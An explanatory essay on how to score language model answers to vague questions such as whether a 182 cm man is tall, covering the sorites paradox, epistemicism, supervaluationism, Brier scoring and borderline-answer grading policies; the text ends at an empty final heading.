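# Scoring model answers when the correct answer is vague

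## Vague questions, unknown answers and answer keys

A word is vague when it has no exact boundary. "Tall", "bald", "heap" and "old" are standard examples. Some men are plainly tall, some plainly are not, and a competent speaker of English would hesitate over those in between. Philosophers have discussed such words since antiquity, and linguists and psychologists later joined them. Vagueness also matters to developers of language models, who test a model by comparing its answers with stored correct answers and use similar comparisons to train it. Many ordinary questions contain vague words, so developers need a rule for scoring "yes", "no", "it's a borderline case" and "I don't know" as answers to them. The choice of rule depends partly on what vagueness is.

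### Borderline cases and the sorites paradox

A borderline case is one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. A question about a borderline case is a vague question. Égré (2026) writes in *Vagueness*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that whether a man of 180 cm is tall "has no absolute answer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses a man of the same height as an example and adds that no investigation of the man or of the concept of tallness could settle the matter.

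Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits the paradox to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain seems too small a change to turn something into a heap, so two grains do not make one either, and neither do three. Repeating this step enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap.

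The sorites argument needs an ordered series of cases, each very slightly different from the next, and a word that is true at one end of the series and false at the other. For example, a man of 200 cm is tall, and if a man is tall, so is a man one millimetre shorter. Repeating that step five hundred times leads to the false conclusion that a man of 150 cm is tall. To block the conclusion, someone seems to have to name the millimetre that separates tall men from the rest, yet people use the word perfectly well without knowing of one. A developer who writes an exact cut-off for "tall" into a test has to pick that millimetre.

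### What vagueness is easily confused with

Ignorance is the nearest neighbour. Égré contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". Counting settles whether she has 11, but a person who has finished counting may still not know what to say about "many". A question has an unknown answer when a definite answer exists and the answerer, or the grader, does not have it. Better methods can turn up such answers. Murder inquiries sometimes stalled when the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have distinct fingerprints. (One school of philosophers holds that vagueness is itself ignorance, of sharp boundaries that nobody can locate.)

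An ambiguous word has several separate meanings. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and a speaker can clear up the confusion by saying which. A speaker can't settle a borderline case of "child" this way, because declaring that "child" means anyone under eighteen introduces a new, exact use of the word. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that "harmful" may mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that once a reader has settled on emotional harm, it is often still unclear whether a given case counts. Égré, however, treats vagueness as a kind of ambiguity in which the competing readings lie close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". For a test, the practical difference is that the writer can fix an ambiguous question by naming the intended sense.

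A word is more general the more it covers. "An adult", in the legal sense of a person aged 18 or over, covers both students and pensioners, but a birth certificate settles whether it applies to someone. If someone asks who broke the window and is told "an adult", the reply is uninformative but clearly true or false. People also call that kind of reply vague in everyday English, and some instructions to graders use the word this way.

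A question can also have no answer until someone supplies missing context, such as a comparison group. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the example of Malik, a five-year-old who stands 130 cm, which is quite tall for a boy of five but not at all tall for a human being. Supplying the comparison group does not remove the vagueness, because "tall for a five-year-old boy" has borderline cases of its own.

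Disputes over values are different again. Two people can know every fact about a tax and still disagree over whether it is fair, because one thinks fairness means equal shares and the other thinks it means shares according to need. Gur-Arieh and colleagues list "justice", "fairness" and "democracy" among the terms whose meaning rival groups contest, and they describe fixing the meaning of such a term as an exercise of power. Deciding whether 182 cm is tall involves little power of that kind. "Fair" can also be vague, even after the parties have agreed on what it should mean.

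### How a model's answer gets a score

Usually, an answer key stores the standard for each question, a grader compares the model's reply with it, and a scoring rule turns the comparison into a number. For example, SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge built at OpenAI (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*), has 4,326 short questions, each with one reference answer. A language model, called a model grader, compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge, and not attempted if it neither fully contains nor contradicts the reference answer.

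The simplest way to turn the grades into a score is to take the share of questions the model got right. Wei and colleagues also describe a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and a penalty for an error. With a penalty of 9 points, a model scores above zero only if it is right on more than 90% of the questions it attempts.

Developers can also use such a score as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to increase its expected reward. For tasks with checkable answers, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the basic form, in which the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Automatic checking suits mathematics and code, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers still need rewards derived from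 people's preferences between answers for subjective or context-dependent tasks. An error in an answer key gives a wrong measure of how good a model is, and it also changes the model if developers use the key in training.

Scoring replies against one stored answer assumes that the question has exactly one correct answer, that the wording is enough to identify it, and that a reply either matches it or does not. SimpleQA tried to meet these conditions by requiring each question to have a "single, indisputable answer". Question writers had to ask "which city" instead of "where", for example, because "where" could also be answered with a company's name. A second person then answered each question independently, and the team dropped the question if the two answers differed or if the second person thought the answer disputable. After a third person answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, the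 team estimated that around 3% of items were faulty. The most common faults were ambiguous questions (such as those that didn't specify driving or flying distance), reputable sources that contradicted each other, and questions with more than one correct answer.

This filtering narrows what a benchmark covers. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) discusses the SimpleQA question about the year in which the Colombian municipality of Sonsón was founded. Because an official date exists, a grader can mark answers right or wrong, but the question doesn't test knowledge of the place's history before its incorporation. Requiring indisputable answers also excludes vague questions such as "Is a man of 182 cm tall?"

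Some newer keys accept a range of answers, but the ranges mostly forgive small errors around a number that the test-makers treat as definite, rather than allow for vagueness. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the original test, gives an acceptable range for many numerical answers. The key for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 now passes. On the same 1,073 questions, the combined score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4% once the ranges were in place. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) likewise accepts 203 to 206 °C for the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene. The longitude of Lilongwe, another item with a range, is less clear-cut, since a city covers an area and has no exact edge.

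None of these keys allows for a borderline answer, meaning one that says the case lies on the boundary. Suppose a test did include the man of 182 cm, with "yes" in the key. "He is a borderline case" does not contain "yes", so it cannot be correct. The definitions don't settle whether "borderline" contradicts "yes", so the grader has to decide whether the answer is incorrect or not attempted. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving context into a model's memory, uses "not attempted" for replies that admit ignorance, refuse, or are "too vague to make a factual claim". A grader following it could easily treat the borderline answer as an abstention, like "I don't know". If the reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, the borderline answer earns 0 under either grade, and only the committed answer "yes" earns 1.

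### Two questions that invite the number 0.7

A pair of questions about height makes the difference between vagueness and ignorance easier to follow in numbers.

The vague question is "Is a man of 182 cm tall?", asked about adult men in one country today so that no context is missing. An admissible cut-off makes "tall" exact in a way that fits how people use the word. This example uses ten equally weighted cut-offs, one at each whole centimetre from 176 to 185 cm. A man is tall on a given cut-off if his height is at least that value. A man of 182 cm reaches the cut-offs from 176 to 182 cm, so he is tall on seven of the ten, or 0.7.

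The cut-offs are stipulated, and different ones would give different figures. Égré illustrates "tall" with a threshold that follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 182 cm then exceeds the threshold with a probability of about 0.66.

A clinic once measured a man's height but has since lost the record, so the answer to "Was this man at least 180 cm?" is unknown. Of ten comparable men, seven were at least 180 cm. With no other evidence, a sensible person would put the probability that he was at least 180 cm at 0.7.

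Suppose the clinic finds the record. If it shows 183 cm, the answer is yes and the 0.7 becomes 1. If it shows 177 cm, the answer is no and the 0.7 becomes 0. No record could settle the vague question in this way, because that question already states the man's height. Measuring him to the tenth of a millimetre would not help. An official could decree that "tall" means 180 cm or more, but that would answer a new and exact question. Even the philosophers who believe in a hidden boundary agree that nobody can discover it.

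Both kinds of uncertainty can occur together. If someone asks whether a man was tall and the record of his height is missing, we don't know his height, and "tall" has no clear boundary. A record of 190 cm would settle the question, because he would reach every plausible cut-off. A record of 182 cm would tell us his height, but it would still be unclear whether he counts as tall.

### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

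A grader who asks a model for a probability instead of a yes or no needs a rule for scoring it. Under a badly chosen rule, a model scores better by exaggerating. Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns. The rule is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage a forecaster "to make careful assessments and to be honest".

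The best-known example for yes-or-no outcomes is the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give it as (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. For the man with the lost record, someone whose real probability is 0.7 can expect the following:

| Stated probability | Score if the record shows yes | Score if it shows no | Expected score |
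|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column is 0.7 times the score for yes plus 0.3 times the score for no, which simplifies to (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, so any departure from 0.7 makes the expected score worse. Squaring is necessary because if the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1.0, and a model in training would learn to claim certainty.

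The rule comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system". In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another gets the best (lowest) score, 0.42, by stating a 0.3 probability of rain every time. Stating 0.2 instead scores 0.44. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores are double those of the single-probability form, and his 0.42 corresponds to 0.21 in the table.

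All of this requires a value for y. A rain gauge can supply one, and so can a clinic that finds its records, but for "Is a man of 182 cm tall?" the grader has to choose one. A model that states 0.7 scores 0.09 if the key has "yes" (y = 1) and 0.49 if it has "no" (y = 0).

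## Whether a borderline question has a hidden right answer

A test writer who puts "yes" in the key for "Is a man of 182 cm tall?" might defend the entry by saying that the question has a right answer, even if nobody can find it. Philosophers who believe this are called epistemicists, and the best known are Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen. If they are right, this is the same kind of question as the one about the man whose record the clinic lost, and vague questions need no scoring rule of their own.

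### The argument for a hidden cut-off

The argument for a hidden right answer starts from the sorites paradox, which reasons down from a clearly tall man, one millimetre at a time, to the conclusion that a man of 150 cm is tall. That conclusion is false, so the premise that a millimetre never makes the difference must be false too. In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a general claim is false only if it has a counterexample, so there must be a height at which a man is tall although a man one millimetre shorter is not. Epistemicists accept this result, which most people find astonishing, and infer that vagueness is ignorance. On their view, "tall" has an exact boundary, perhaps at 1,804 mm, but we don't know where it is.

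Philosophers who think vague words have sharp boundaries also have to explain why nobody can find them. Williamson argues that knowledge needs a margin for error, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Suppose the boundary for "tall" is at 1,804 mm and a woman judges that a man of exactly that height is tall. She is right, but only by luck, because she would have said the same of a man of 1,803 mm and been wrong. She can know that a man is tall only if he is far enough above the boundary that a slightly shorter man would also be tall. Nobody can therefore know that the shortest tall man is tall, so nobody can pick him out. Trying to work out the boundary from how people talk is also hopeless, because it depends on the habits of a great many speakers. Williamson compares it to the weather in the distant future. Sorensen argues instead that nothing in the world makes a borderline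 statement true or false, so an investigator has nothing to detect.

The weakest step is probably the one from "it is false that a millimetre never makes the difference" to "there is a particular height where it does". Intuitionists accept that something exists only if one could in principle produce an example, so they can deny that a millimetre never matters without agreeing that a boundary exists. Other philosophers keep the theorems of classical logic but hold that no single admissible cut-off is the correct one.

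Under epistemicism, the ten cut-offs from 176 to 185 cm in the running example are candidates for the one real boundary, each with a probability of 0.1, and 0.7 is the probability that the boundary lies at 182 cm or below. The Brier score then applies just as it does to the lost record, except that nobody will ever learn the outcome. If a test writer enters "yes" for the man of 182 cm, that answer has a 0.3 probability of being wrong. So even if epistemicism is true, it doesn't give test writers an answer key. They normally leave out questions whose answers nobody knows, and an epistemicist could reasonably do the same with vague ones.

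### What could put the boundary there

The usual objection is that how people use the word "tall" could not fix a boundary to the millimetre, since no speaker intends one and no dictionary gives one. Many critics grant that a hidden boundary is logically possible but find it extremely implausible that such an imprecise word has one that exact.

MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* adds an argument against hidden boundaries, based on how people communicate. Suppose someone points at a heap of coloured pills and says "This one is red", but when asked which pill she means, can say only that it is one of the red ones. She has not told anyone anything definite. If "large apple" had an exact boundary that neither speaker nor hearer knew, people who talked about large apples would always be in her position, yet they understand each other well enough to sort apples.

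Williamson replies that critics expect too much of deliberate decisions, because words get much of their meaning by default. In his view, some boundaries may be more natural for a word to pick out than others, and a statement is false if nothing makes it true. But a grader can't use that last principle to mark every borderline case "no", because nobody can tell whether usage has made the statement true.

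Epistemicists have a better argument, which MacFarlane calls powerful although he rejects their view. Their rivals seem to need hidden boundaries too. Someone who says that borderline statements are neither true nor false has to say where the plainly true ones stop, and someone who uses degrees of truth needs a height at which the degree first falls below 1. The running example has such a boundary at 185 cm, because a man of that height reaches all ten cut-offs and a man of 184.9 cm reaches only nine. If every theory has unexplained sharp lines, an epistemicist can say that we may as well accept one line and keep the ordinary logic.

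Other critics point to attitudes that should make sense if boundaries existed. Someone can fear having missed a train by a second, but the philosopher Hartry Field denies that anyone rational could fear having crossed the line into old age a moment ago. Nicholas Smith thinks that nobody can even guess that baldness begins at the 400th hair. A simple explanation is that anyone who understands "old" or "bald" knows there is no such threshold. An epistemicist can reply that if I am willing to bet against each of ten possible cut-offs at any odds, and one of them is the real boundary, I am bound to lose one of the bets, so I should give each cut-off some small probability. But this argument works only if one of the bets can be lost, and Wright, in *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*, observes that a borderline case has no outcome to bet on.

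### Tests for telling the two apart

One test is whether more evidence would settle the question. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. If that doesn't settle it, she can check a chart of weight for height, and then ask how much of his weight is fat. He is a borderline case in the sense used here only if no possible method could answer the question. The test separates vague questions from ordinary unknown ones, but it can't refute epistemicism, because epistemicists also say that no method will find the boundary.

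It is also easy to call a question borderline too soon. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though the question of where it begins sounds as if it has no definite answer. Cold is the absence of heat, but many physicists stopped asking which was the absence of the other after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. A test writer who labels a question borderline because the answer isn't obvious may reward models for giving up.

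Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, compares two questions that we don't want to answer yes or no. One is whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and the other is whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. Someone who knew all the relevant facts would answer the question about life but, Dorr thinks, would still be reluctant to answer the one about the glass. An epistemicist, who believes that "pretty full" has a hidden boundary, will reply that this person doesn't know all the relevant facts, because she doesn't know where the boundary lies. The example shows how different the two questions feel, but it gives someone who already believes in hidden boundaries no reason to stop.

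A more useful test for scoring is what we learn from being told that a case is borderline. Crosscombe and Lawry (2016), in *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus*, use the statement "Ethel is short". They suppose that anyone below a lower height is absolutely short and anyone above an upper height is not short. If we learn that Ethel is borderline short, we learn that her height lies between the two, but if we learn only that it is unknown whether she is short, we learn nothing about her height. They therefore treat "borderline" as a third truth value, halfway between false and true, and apply it only to statements that can have borderline cases, which excludes "Ethel is strictly less than 1.4 metres tall".

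In the running example, suppose a user asks whether a certain man is tall, and the model has his height but the user doesn't. If the model replies "He's a borderline case," the user learns that the man reaches some but not all of the ten cut-offs, so he is at least 176 cm and under 185 cm tall. The reply "I don't know" rules out no heights. A grader who marks both replies "not attempted" ignores the information in the first.

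Crosscombe and Lawry's test doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, though. It shows that a borderline answer differs from ordinary ignorance, which epistemicists don't deny. They can distinguish "nobody has told me his height" from "nobody could tell whether he is tall even after measuring him". The second statement is as informative as "borderline", because it is true only of men in the middle range. Graders therefore have a reason to keep borderline answers separate from "I don't know" whichever theory is true.

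### Experiments on ordinary speakers

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what ordinary speakers would say, which psychologists can test. *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (Bonini, Osherson, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) sets out rival hypotheses about why speakers feel unsure whether words like "tall" and "red" apply to in-between cases. The researchers tested these hypotheses on Italian speakers and favoured a psychological version of the view that vagueness is ignorance.

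Other researchers have disputed both the interpretation and the experiments. Alxatib and Pelletier, in *On the Psychology of Truth-Gaps*, argue that the same data better support a "gap" theory, on which borderline statements are neither true nor false, and report further experiments that they also take to favour gaps. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, found several faults in the original method and did not get the same results when they ran revised experiments.

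The same survey answers can support both readings. Suppose people say "he is tall" is true only of men who are 185 cm or taller, and false only of men under 176 cm. A gap theorist will say that they leave out the heights in between because neither "true" nor "false" fits there. An epistemicist will say that people would rather stay silent than risk a mistake about a boundary they can't locate. Surveys of this kind can show how speakers use a word, and they should count against a theory that predicts the wrong behaviour. But an epistemicist who puts the boundary beyond everyone's knowledge can accommodate almost any pattern of hesitation, so I would not base an answer key on these results.

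### Whether a plain yes is a mistake

A grader can leave open whether hidden boundaries exist and ask whether a model does anything wrong by answering "yes" about the man of 182 cm.

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer holds that nobody can know a borderline statement to be true or to be false. In an example that Wright quotes, you hold a borderline red ball in perfect light. You can see exactly what colour it is and you know what "red" means, but you still can't justifiably say that it is red or that it isn't. You can't even imagine what further discovery would help. Schiffer concludes that nobody can know whether the ball is red. If people should assert only what they know, then both a plain "yes" and a plain "no" are mistakes.

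Wright accepts most of this as a description of being stuck, but he does not accept the conclusion. Another person might look at the same ball in the same light and be just barely inclined to call it red. You can't show that she has gone beyond the evidence, because you may be making too little of it.

Wright gives several reasons for tolerating a verdict on a borderline case. Ordinary speakers tolerate such verdicts, and calling a reddish-orange patch red doesn't show bad eyesight or poor English. If we knew that such opinions could never be knowledge, forming them would be irrational, and Wright doubts that the best theory of vagueness would imply that everyone is irrational in this way. He also argues from words like "bald", which describe something one can see. It is plausible that if a man is bald, someone well placed could know it, and that if he isn't, someone could know that too.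 If we also knew that nobody could know either thing about a borderline man, it would follow that he is neither bald nor not bald, which is a contradiction. Williamson avoids the contradiction by denying that baldness is always detectable. Wright thinks it more reasonable to doubt that knowledge is impossible in these cases.

Wright himself doesn't claim that anyone knows the answer to a borderline question. He imagines two people, Aye and Nay, who give opposite verdicts on the same case. Aye must think Nay is mistaken, because she can't hold her own opinion and also believe its opposite. But she isn't in a position to claim that she knows. Wright compares her to someone who has carefully counted a large bag of marbles and still believes the count, but admits when pressed that it could be off.

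The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives an argument for a stricter standard. If I concede that my ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", I concede that I don't know it is seaworthy, and I shouldn't go on believing that it is. The entry also describes a language teacher who checks whether pupils recognise borderline cases. A pupil who takes "noonish" to mean "within ten minutes of noon" hasn't mastered the ending "-ish". But the entry also cites Diana Raffman's finding that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which is some evidence that recognising borderline cases is optional.

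Wright and Schiffer differ less in practice than they appear to. Both would forbid a model to say "I know that he is tall" and allow it to decline to give a verdict, but they disagree about whether it may simply say "yes". Wright's reasons apply best to a qualified verdict such as "I'd call him tall", and a grader who follows him could accept that reply but mark down "Yes, definitely, and anyone who disagrees has misunderstood the word". The ferry example is harder to answer when a user will act on the reply.

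### Choosing arbitrarily and keeping to the choice

If either verdict is permissible, a model still needs some way to pick one. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, uses an example to work out a rule for such choices. A man called Alpha will soon enter a machine, and a man called Omega will come out. Because of what happens in the machine, it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself, and a broker offers him an investment that costs him 100 dollars now and pays Omega thousands later.

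If the machine gave Alpha an even chance of surviving, he would weigh the two outcomes, and on Williams's figures he should invest. But Williams thinks Alpha should not average the outcomes when nothing settles whether Omega is Alpha. Investing is best if Omega is Alpha and worst if he isn't, so Alpha may either invest or not. Williams adds that Alpha should choose at random, giving each option a probability equal to the share of admissible ways of settling the matter on which that option is best.

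Alpha's choice then limits his later ones. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half the money to cancel Omega's payment. If he were free to choose afresh, he could accept, and he would have lost 50 dollars for nothing. Williams prevents this with a kind of scoreboard. Each time Alpha acts, he rules out the ways of settling the matter on which that action would have been wrong, and he chooses from those that remain.

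Williams applies the same rule to speech, so it also applies to "tall". A model that must answer yes or no about the man of 182 cm answers "yes" with probability 0.7. A "yes" rules out the cut-offs at 183, 184 and 185 cm, and a "no" rules out the other seven. The table gives the probability of a "yes" to the next question.

| Height in the next question | If asked first | After "yes" at 182 cm | After "no" at 182 cm |
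|---|---|---|---|
| 178 cm | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 180 cm | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 184 cm | 0.90 | 1 | 0.67 |

The model can never call one man tall and then deny that a taller man is tall. The rule also explains the pull people feel when led through a sorites series one step at a time. In Williams's version, 99 borderline patches run from red to orange. A speaker who has called the first 90 red still has a nine in ten chance of calling the next one red, although that patch would probably get a "no" if judged on its own. Williams admits that the rule doesn't easily fit people who revise their verdicts.

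The philosopher Adam Elga found a difficulty. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a few dollars to wait five minutes before deciding. Waiting has no downside and leaves all his options open, so he should obviously wait. But Alpha knows that he will then choose at random. If Omega is Alpha, waiting means a 50% chance of failing to invest, and if Omega isn't Alpha, a 50% chance of investing for a stranger. Either way he would do better to decide now, so the rule forbids him to wait. Williams answers that one can assess whole plans instead of single choices, so that waiting and then investing counts as one option. Alternatively, one can say that Alpha makes up his mind when he chooses and comes to believe that he is, or isn't, Omega. Elga had objected to a similar proposal about ordinary uncertainty because it has people changing their beliefs without new evidence.

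One could also object that an arbitrary choice doesn't bind anyone later, because what it is rational to do now depends on one's present state of mind. Alpha has a reason to keep to his choice, because otherwise he loses money. A model that has called a 180 cm man tall has a reason not to deny, later in the same conversation, that a 184 cm man is tall, because no admissible cut-off makes both statements true. Such a reason is harder to find across separate conversations, where the model may have no record of what it said. If Alpha's memory were wiped and the broker asked him again, Williams would expect him to choose differently some of the time. A grader who takes this rule seriously should therefore look for consistency within a conversation and expect variation between conversations.

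### Vagueness as indecision

MacFarlane also thinks speakers may go either way, but he doesn't think they are reporting a fact when they do. In his example, a new worker at an apple-sorting plant can see each apple's size from millimetre marks on the belt. When the supervisor picks up an 84 mm apple and says "This is a large one", the worker learns nothing new about its size, because the supervisor is proposing to count apples of that size and above as large. If the worker accepts, they share a plan that rules out any cut-off above 84 mm and leaves lower ones open. On this account, vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines. MacFarlane returned to the idea in a series of lectures, *Indeterminacy as Indecision* (2020).

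The supervisor could then say that an 83 mm apple is not large. Most people would find that odd, but MacFarlane thinks it is odd for practical reasons. An admissions office that accepts or rejects applicants would be foolish to fix an exact cutoff score before reading the files, since it may want to move the cutoff once it sees how the scores cluster. We resist sharp lines because we usually want to be free to adjust them later. A sorting plant that has a rule to teach may need a sharp line.

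On this view, answering "yes" to "Is a man of 182 cm tall?" is a proposal to count men of 182 cm and over as tall, and it should be judged by whether it suits the purpose. But a test question asked without context has no purpose. If a clothing company needs a cut-off for its "tall" range, "yes, start at 182 cm" might be a good or a bad suggestion. Without such a setting, a grader has little reason to prefer either answer. There is also nobody to accept the proposal, and a user who takes it for a report of fact will misunderstand it.

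### Two grading policies

These views support two ways of scoring committed answers. The permissive policy, which fits the views of Wright, Williams and MacFarlane, accepts either "yes" or "no" to a borderline question and checks that the answers are consistent with each other. A grader might ask in one conversation whether men of 178, 180, 182 and 184 cm are tall. Five of the sixteen possible sets of yes-or-no answers are consistent with a single cut-off. Any of the five passes, so a model that answers by tossing a coin would pass about 31% of the time. Asking about more heights makes the check harder to pass by luck, and the model must still give the ordinary answers for clear cases such as 150 and 200 cm. A model can't fail a single borderline question, so the grader learns nothing from asking only one. Wright's version would also have to accept a model that declines to choose, since he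 thinks a fully competent speaker may have no opinion.

The strict policy accepts only the answer that the case is borderline. This fits Schiffer's view, and also the view that a competent speaker should recognise a borderline case on seeing one. A model that answers "yes" for the man of 182 cm scores nothing on that question, even if its answers about every other height are consistent.

If Schiffer is right, the permissive policy gives full marks for assertions that nobody could be in a position to make. It doesn't distinguish a model that understands "tall" from one that has adopted 180 cm as an exact rule, because both are consistent, and using it as a training reward would give the model no reason to mention that a case is borderline. If Wright or MacFarlane is right, the strict policy marks competent speakers wrong for a permissible opinion or a sensible proposal. It also requires the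 grader to decide which cases are borderline, and "borderline" is itself vague. In the running example, "yes" would earn full marks at 185 cm and nothing at 184.9 cm.

Epistemicism is a problem for both policies, but less so for the strict one. If there is a hidden boundary, one of the two answers the permissive grader accepts is false. Epistemicists agree that nobody can know which answer is true, so they could accept the strict grader's preferred answer, "it's a borderline case", as a way of saying so. They would object only if the model added that there is no fact of the matter, and a grader can stay neutral by neither awarding nor deducting marks for that addition.

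## Scoring against every admissible cut-off

A grader who doubts that "tall" has a hidden boundary can use all ten cut-offs in the running example, from 176 to 185 cm. Supervaluationism is the theory of vagueness built on this idea, and *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) gave it its classic form.

### Supertrue, superfalse and neither

Fine treats vagueness as a gap in meaning and illustrates it with an invented word. Suppose the only rules for "nice" are that any number above 15 is nice and any number below 13 is not. The rules leave 13, 14 and 15 open. Speakers could complete the word by counting 14 and above as nice, or by counting 15 and above, without breaking either rule, so both completions are admissible. Someone who declared that 20 isn't nice would be changing the word's meaning. Ordinary use settles the clear cases of "tall" in much the same way, without written rules, and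 leaves the cases in between open.

A vague statement is supertrue if it is true on every admissible cut-off, superfalse if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise. "A man of 190 cm is tall" is supertrue because he reaches all ten cut-offs, and "A man of 170 cm is tall" is superfalse because he reaches none. "A man of 182 cm is tall" is neither, since it is true on only seven. Fine equates truth with supertruth. He argues that making a word more precise should never make a true statement false. He would not count the statement about the man of 182 cm as true, because choosing one of the other three cut-offs would make it false.

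A compound statement can be supertrue even when neither half is. "He is tall or he is not" is true of the man of 182 cm on every cut-off, because seven cut-offs make the first half true and the other three make the second half true. A compound statement can also be superfalse even when neither half is. "A man of 182 cm is tall but a man of 183 cm is not" is false on every cut-off, because a man of 183 cm reaches any cut-off that a man of 182 cm reaches.

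Fine calls these logical links between borderline statements penumbral connections, and he uses them against theories that simply add a third truth value, "indefinite". Imagine a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing can be both. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, since one could make both words precise in a way that makes it true. The parts of both statements are all indefinite, so no truth table based only on the values of the parts can give both results. Theories that use degrees of truth have the same problem if they calculate the degree of a compound from the degrees of its parts. A link of this kind makes "yes" about 182 cm and "no" about 183 cm inconsistent.

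The theory also blocks the sorites paradox. On every cut-off, there is some height at which one centimetre makes the difference between tall and not tall, so the premise that a centimetre never matters is superfalse. Iacona, in *Vagueness and Relative Truth*, explains why people find the premise convincing anyway: they use vague words without choosing a cut-off, so it doesn't occur to them that one might fall near the case they are considering. However, the theory also makes "There is a height at which a man is tall although a man one centimetre shorter is not" supertrue, although no particular height fits the description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supervaluationists add, when pressed, that they don't mean there really is a sharp threshold.

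If truth is equated with supertruth, "It is true that a man of 182 cm is tall" is false, because he reaches only seven of the ten cut-offs. A model should then answer "no" to "Is it true that a man of 182 cm is tall?", while "Is a man of 182 cm tall?" has no correct yes-or-no answer. Few users would expect the two questions to need different answers. Iacona avoids this problem with what he calls "supervaluationism without supertruth", on which a vague sentence is true or false only relative to a cut-off. A grader can take the same position, because scoring requires a list of cut-offs and a way of combining the results, and neither depends on a definition of truth.

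### Worst case, best case and share

The grader marks an answer 1 or 0 under each cut-off. The answer "yes" about the man of 182 cm gets seven 1s and three 0s. The grader can then take the lowest mark (the worst case), the highest mark (the best case) or the weighted average (the share).

| Answer | Worst case | Best case | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" about 182 cm | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| "No" about 182 cm | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
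| "Yes" about 190 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Yes" about 150 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "A man of 182 cm is tall or he is not" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "A man of 182 cm is tall but one of 183 cm is not" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the worst-case rule, a model should assert only what is true wherever the line is drawn. For committed answers, this is the same as the strict policy, and it makes sense when someone will rely on the reply. But the rule gives "yes" the same zero for someone 182 cm tall as for someone 150 cm tall, so a model trained on these scores would not learn which mistake is worse. It also gives full marks to "he is tall or he is not", which a model could say about anyone, so the grader has to require an answer to the question.

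Under the best-case rule, an answer passes if at least one reasonable cut-off supports it. Some philosophers, known as subvaluationists, define truth this way and accept that "he is tall" and "he is not tall" are both true of a borderline man. A grader can apply the rule without adopting their definition of truth. The rule allows either answer, but "he is both tall and not tall" scores 0 because it is false on every cut-off.

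The share is the average mark from a grader who draws one of the cut-offs at random and then marks strictly by it. It rewards siding with the majority of cut-offs. A model that can only say yes or no does best by answering "no" up to 179 cm and "yes" from 181 cm upwards, and at 180 cm both answers score the same. Training on the share alone would in effect teach such a model a sharp boundary.

None of the three rules can score the reply "He's a borderline case" one cut-off at a time, because each cut-off sorts every man into tall or not tall. The reply describes the whole set of cut-offs. *Degree supervaluational logic* (Williams 2010) sets out the usual way of handling this, with an operator "it is determinate that" defined over all the cut-offs at once. A man is a borderline case if it is not determinate that he is tall and not determinate that he isn't. The answer key then has three entries: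 "tall" from 185 cm, "borderline" from 176 cm up to 185 cm, and "not tall" below 176 cm. If the borderline answer scores 1 when it matches the key, a model that gives it for a man of 182 cm gains nothing over "yes" under the best-case rule, 0.3 under the share rule, and a full point under the worst-case rule.

### The best case in machine learning

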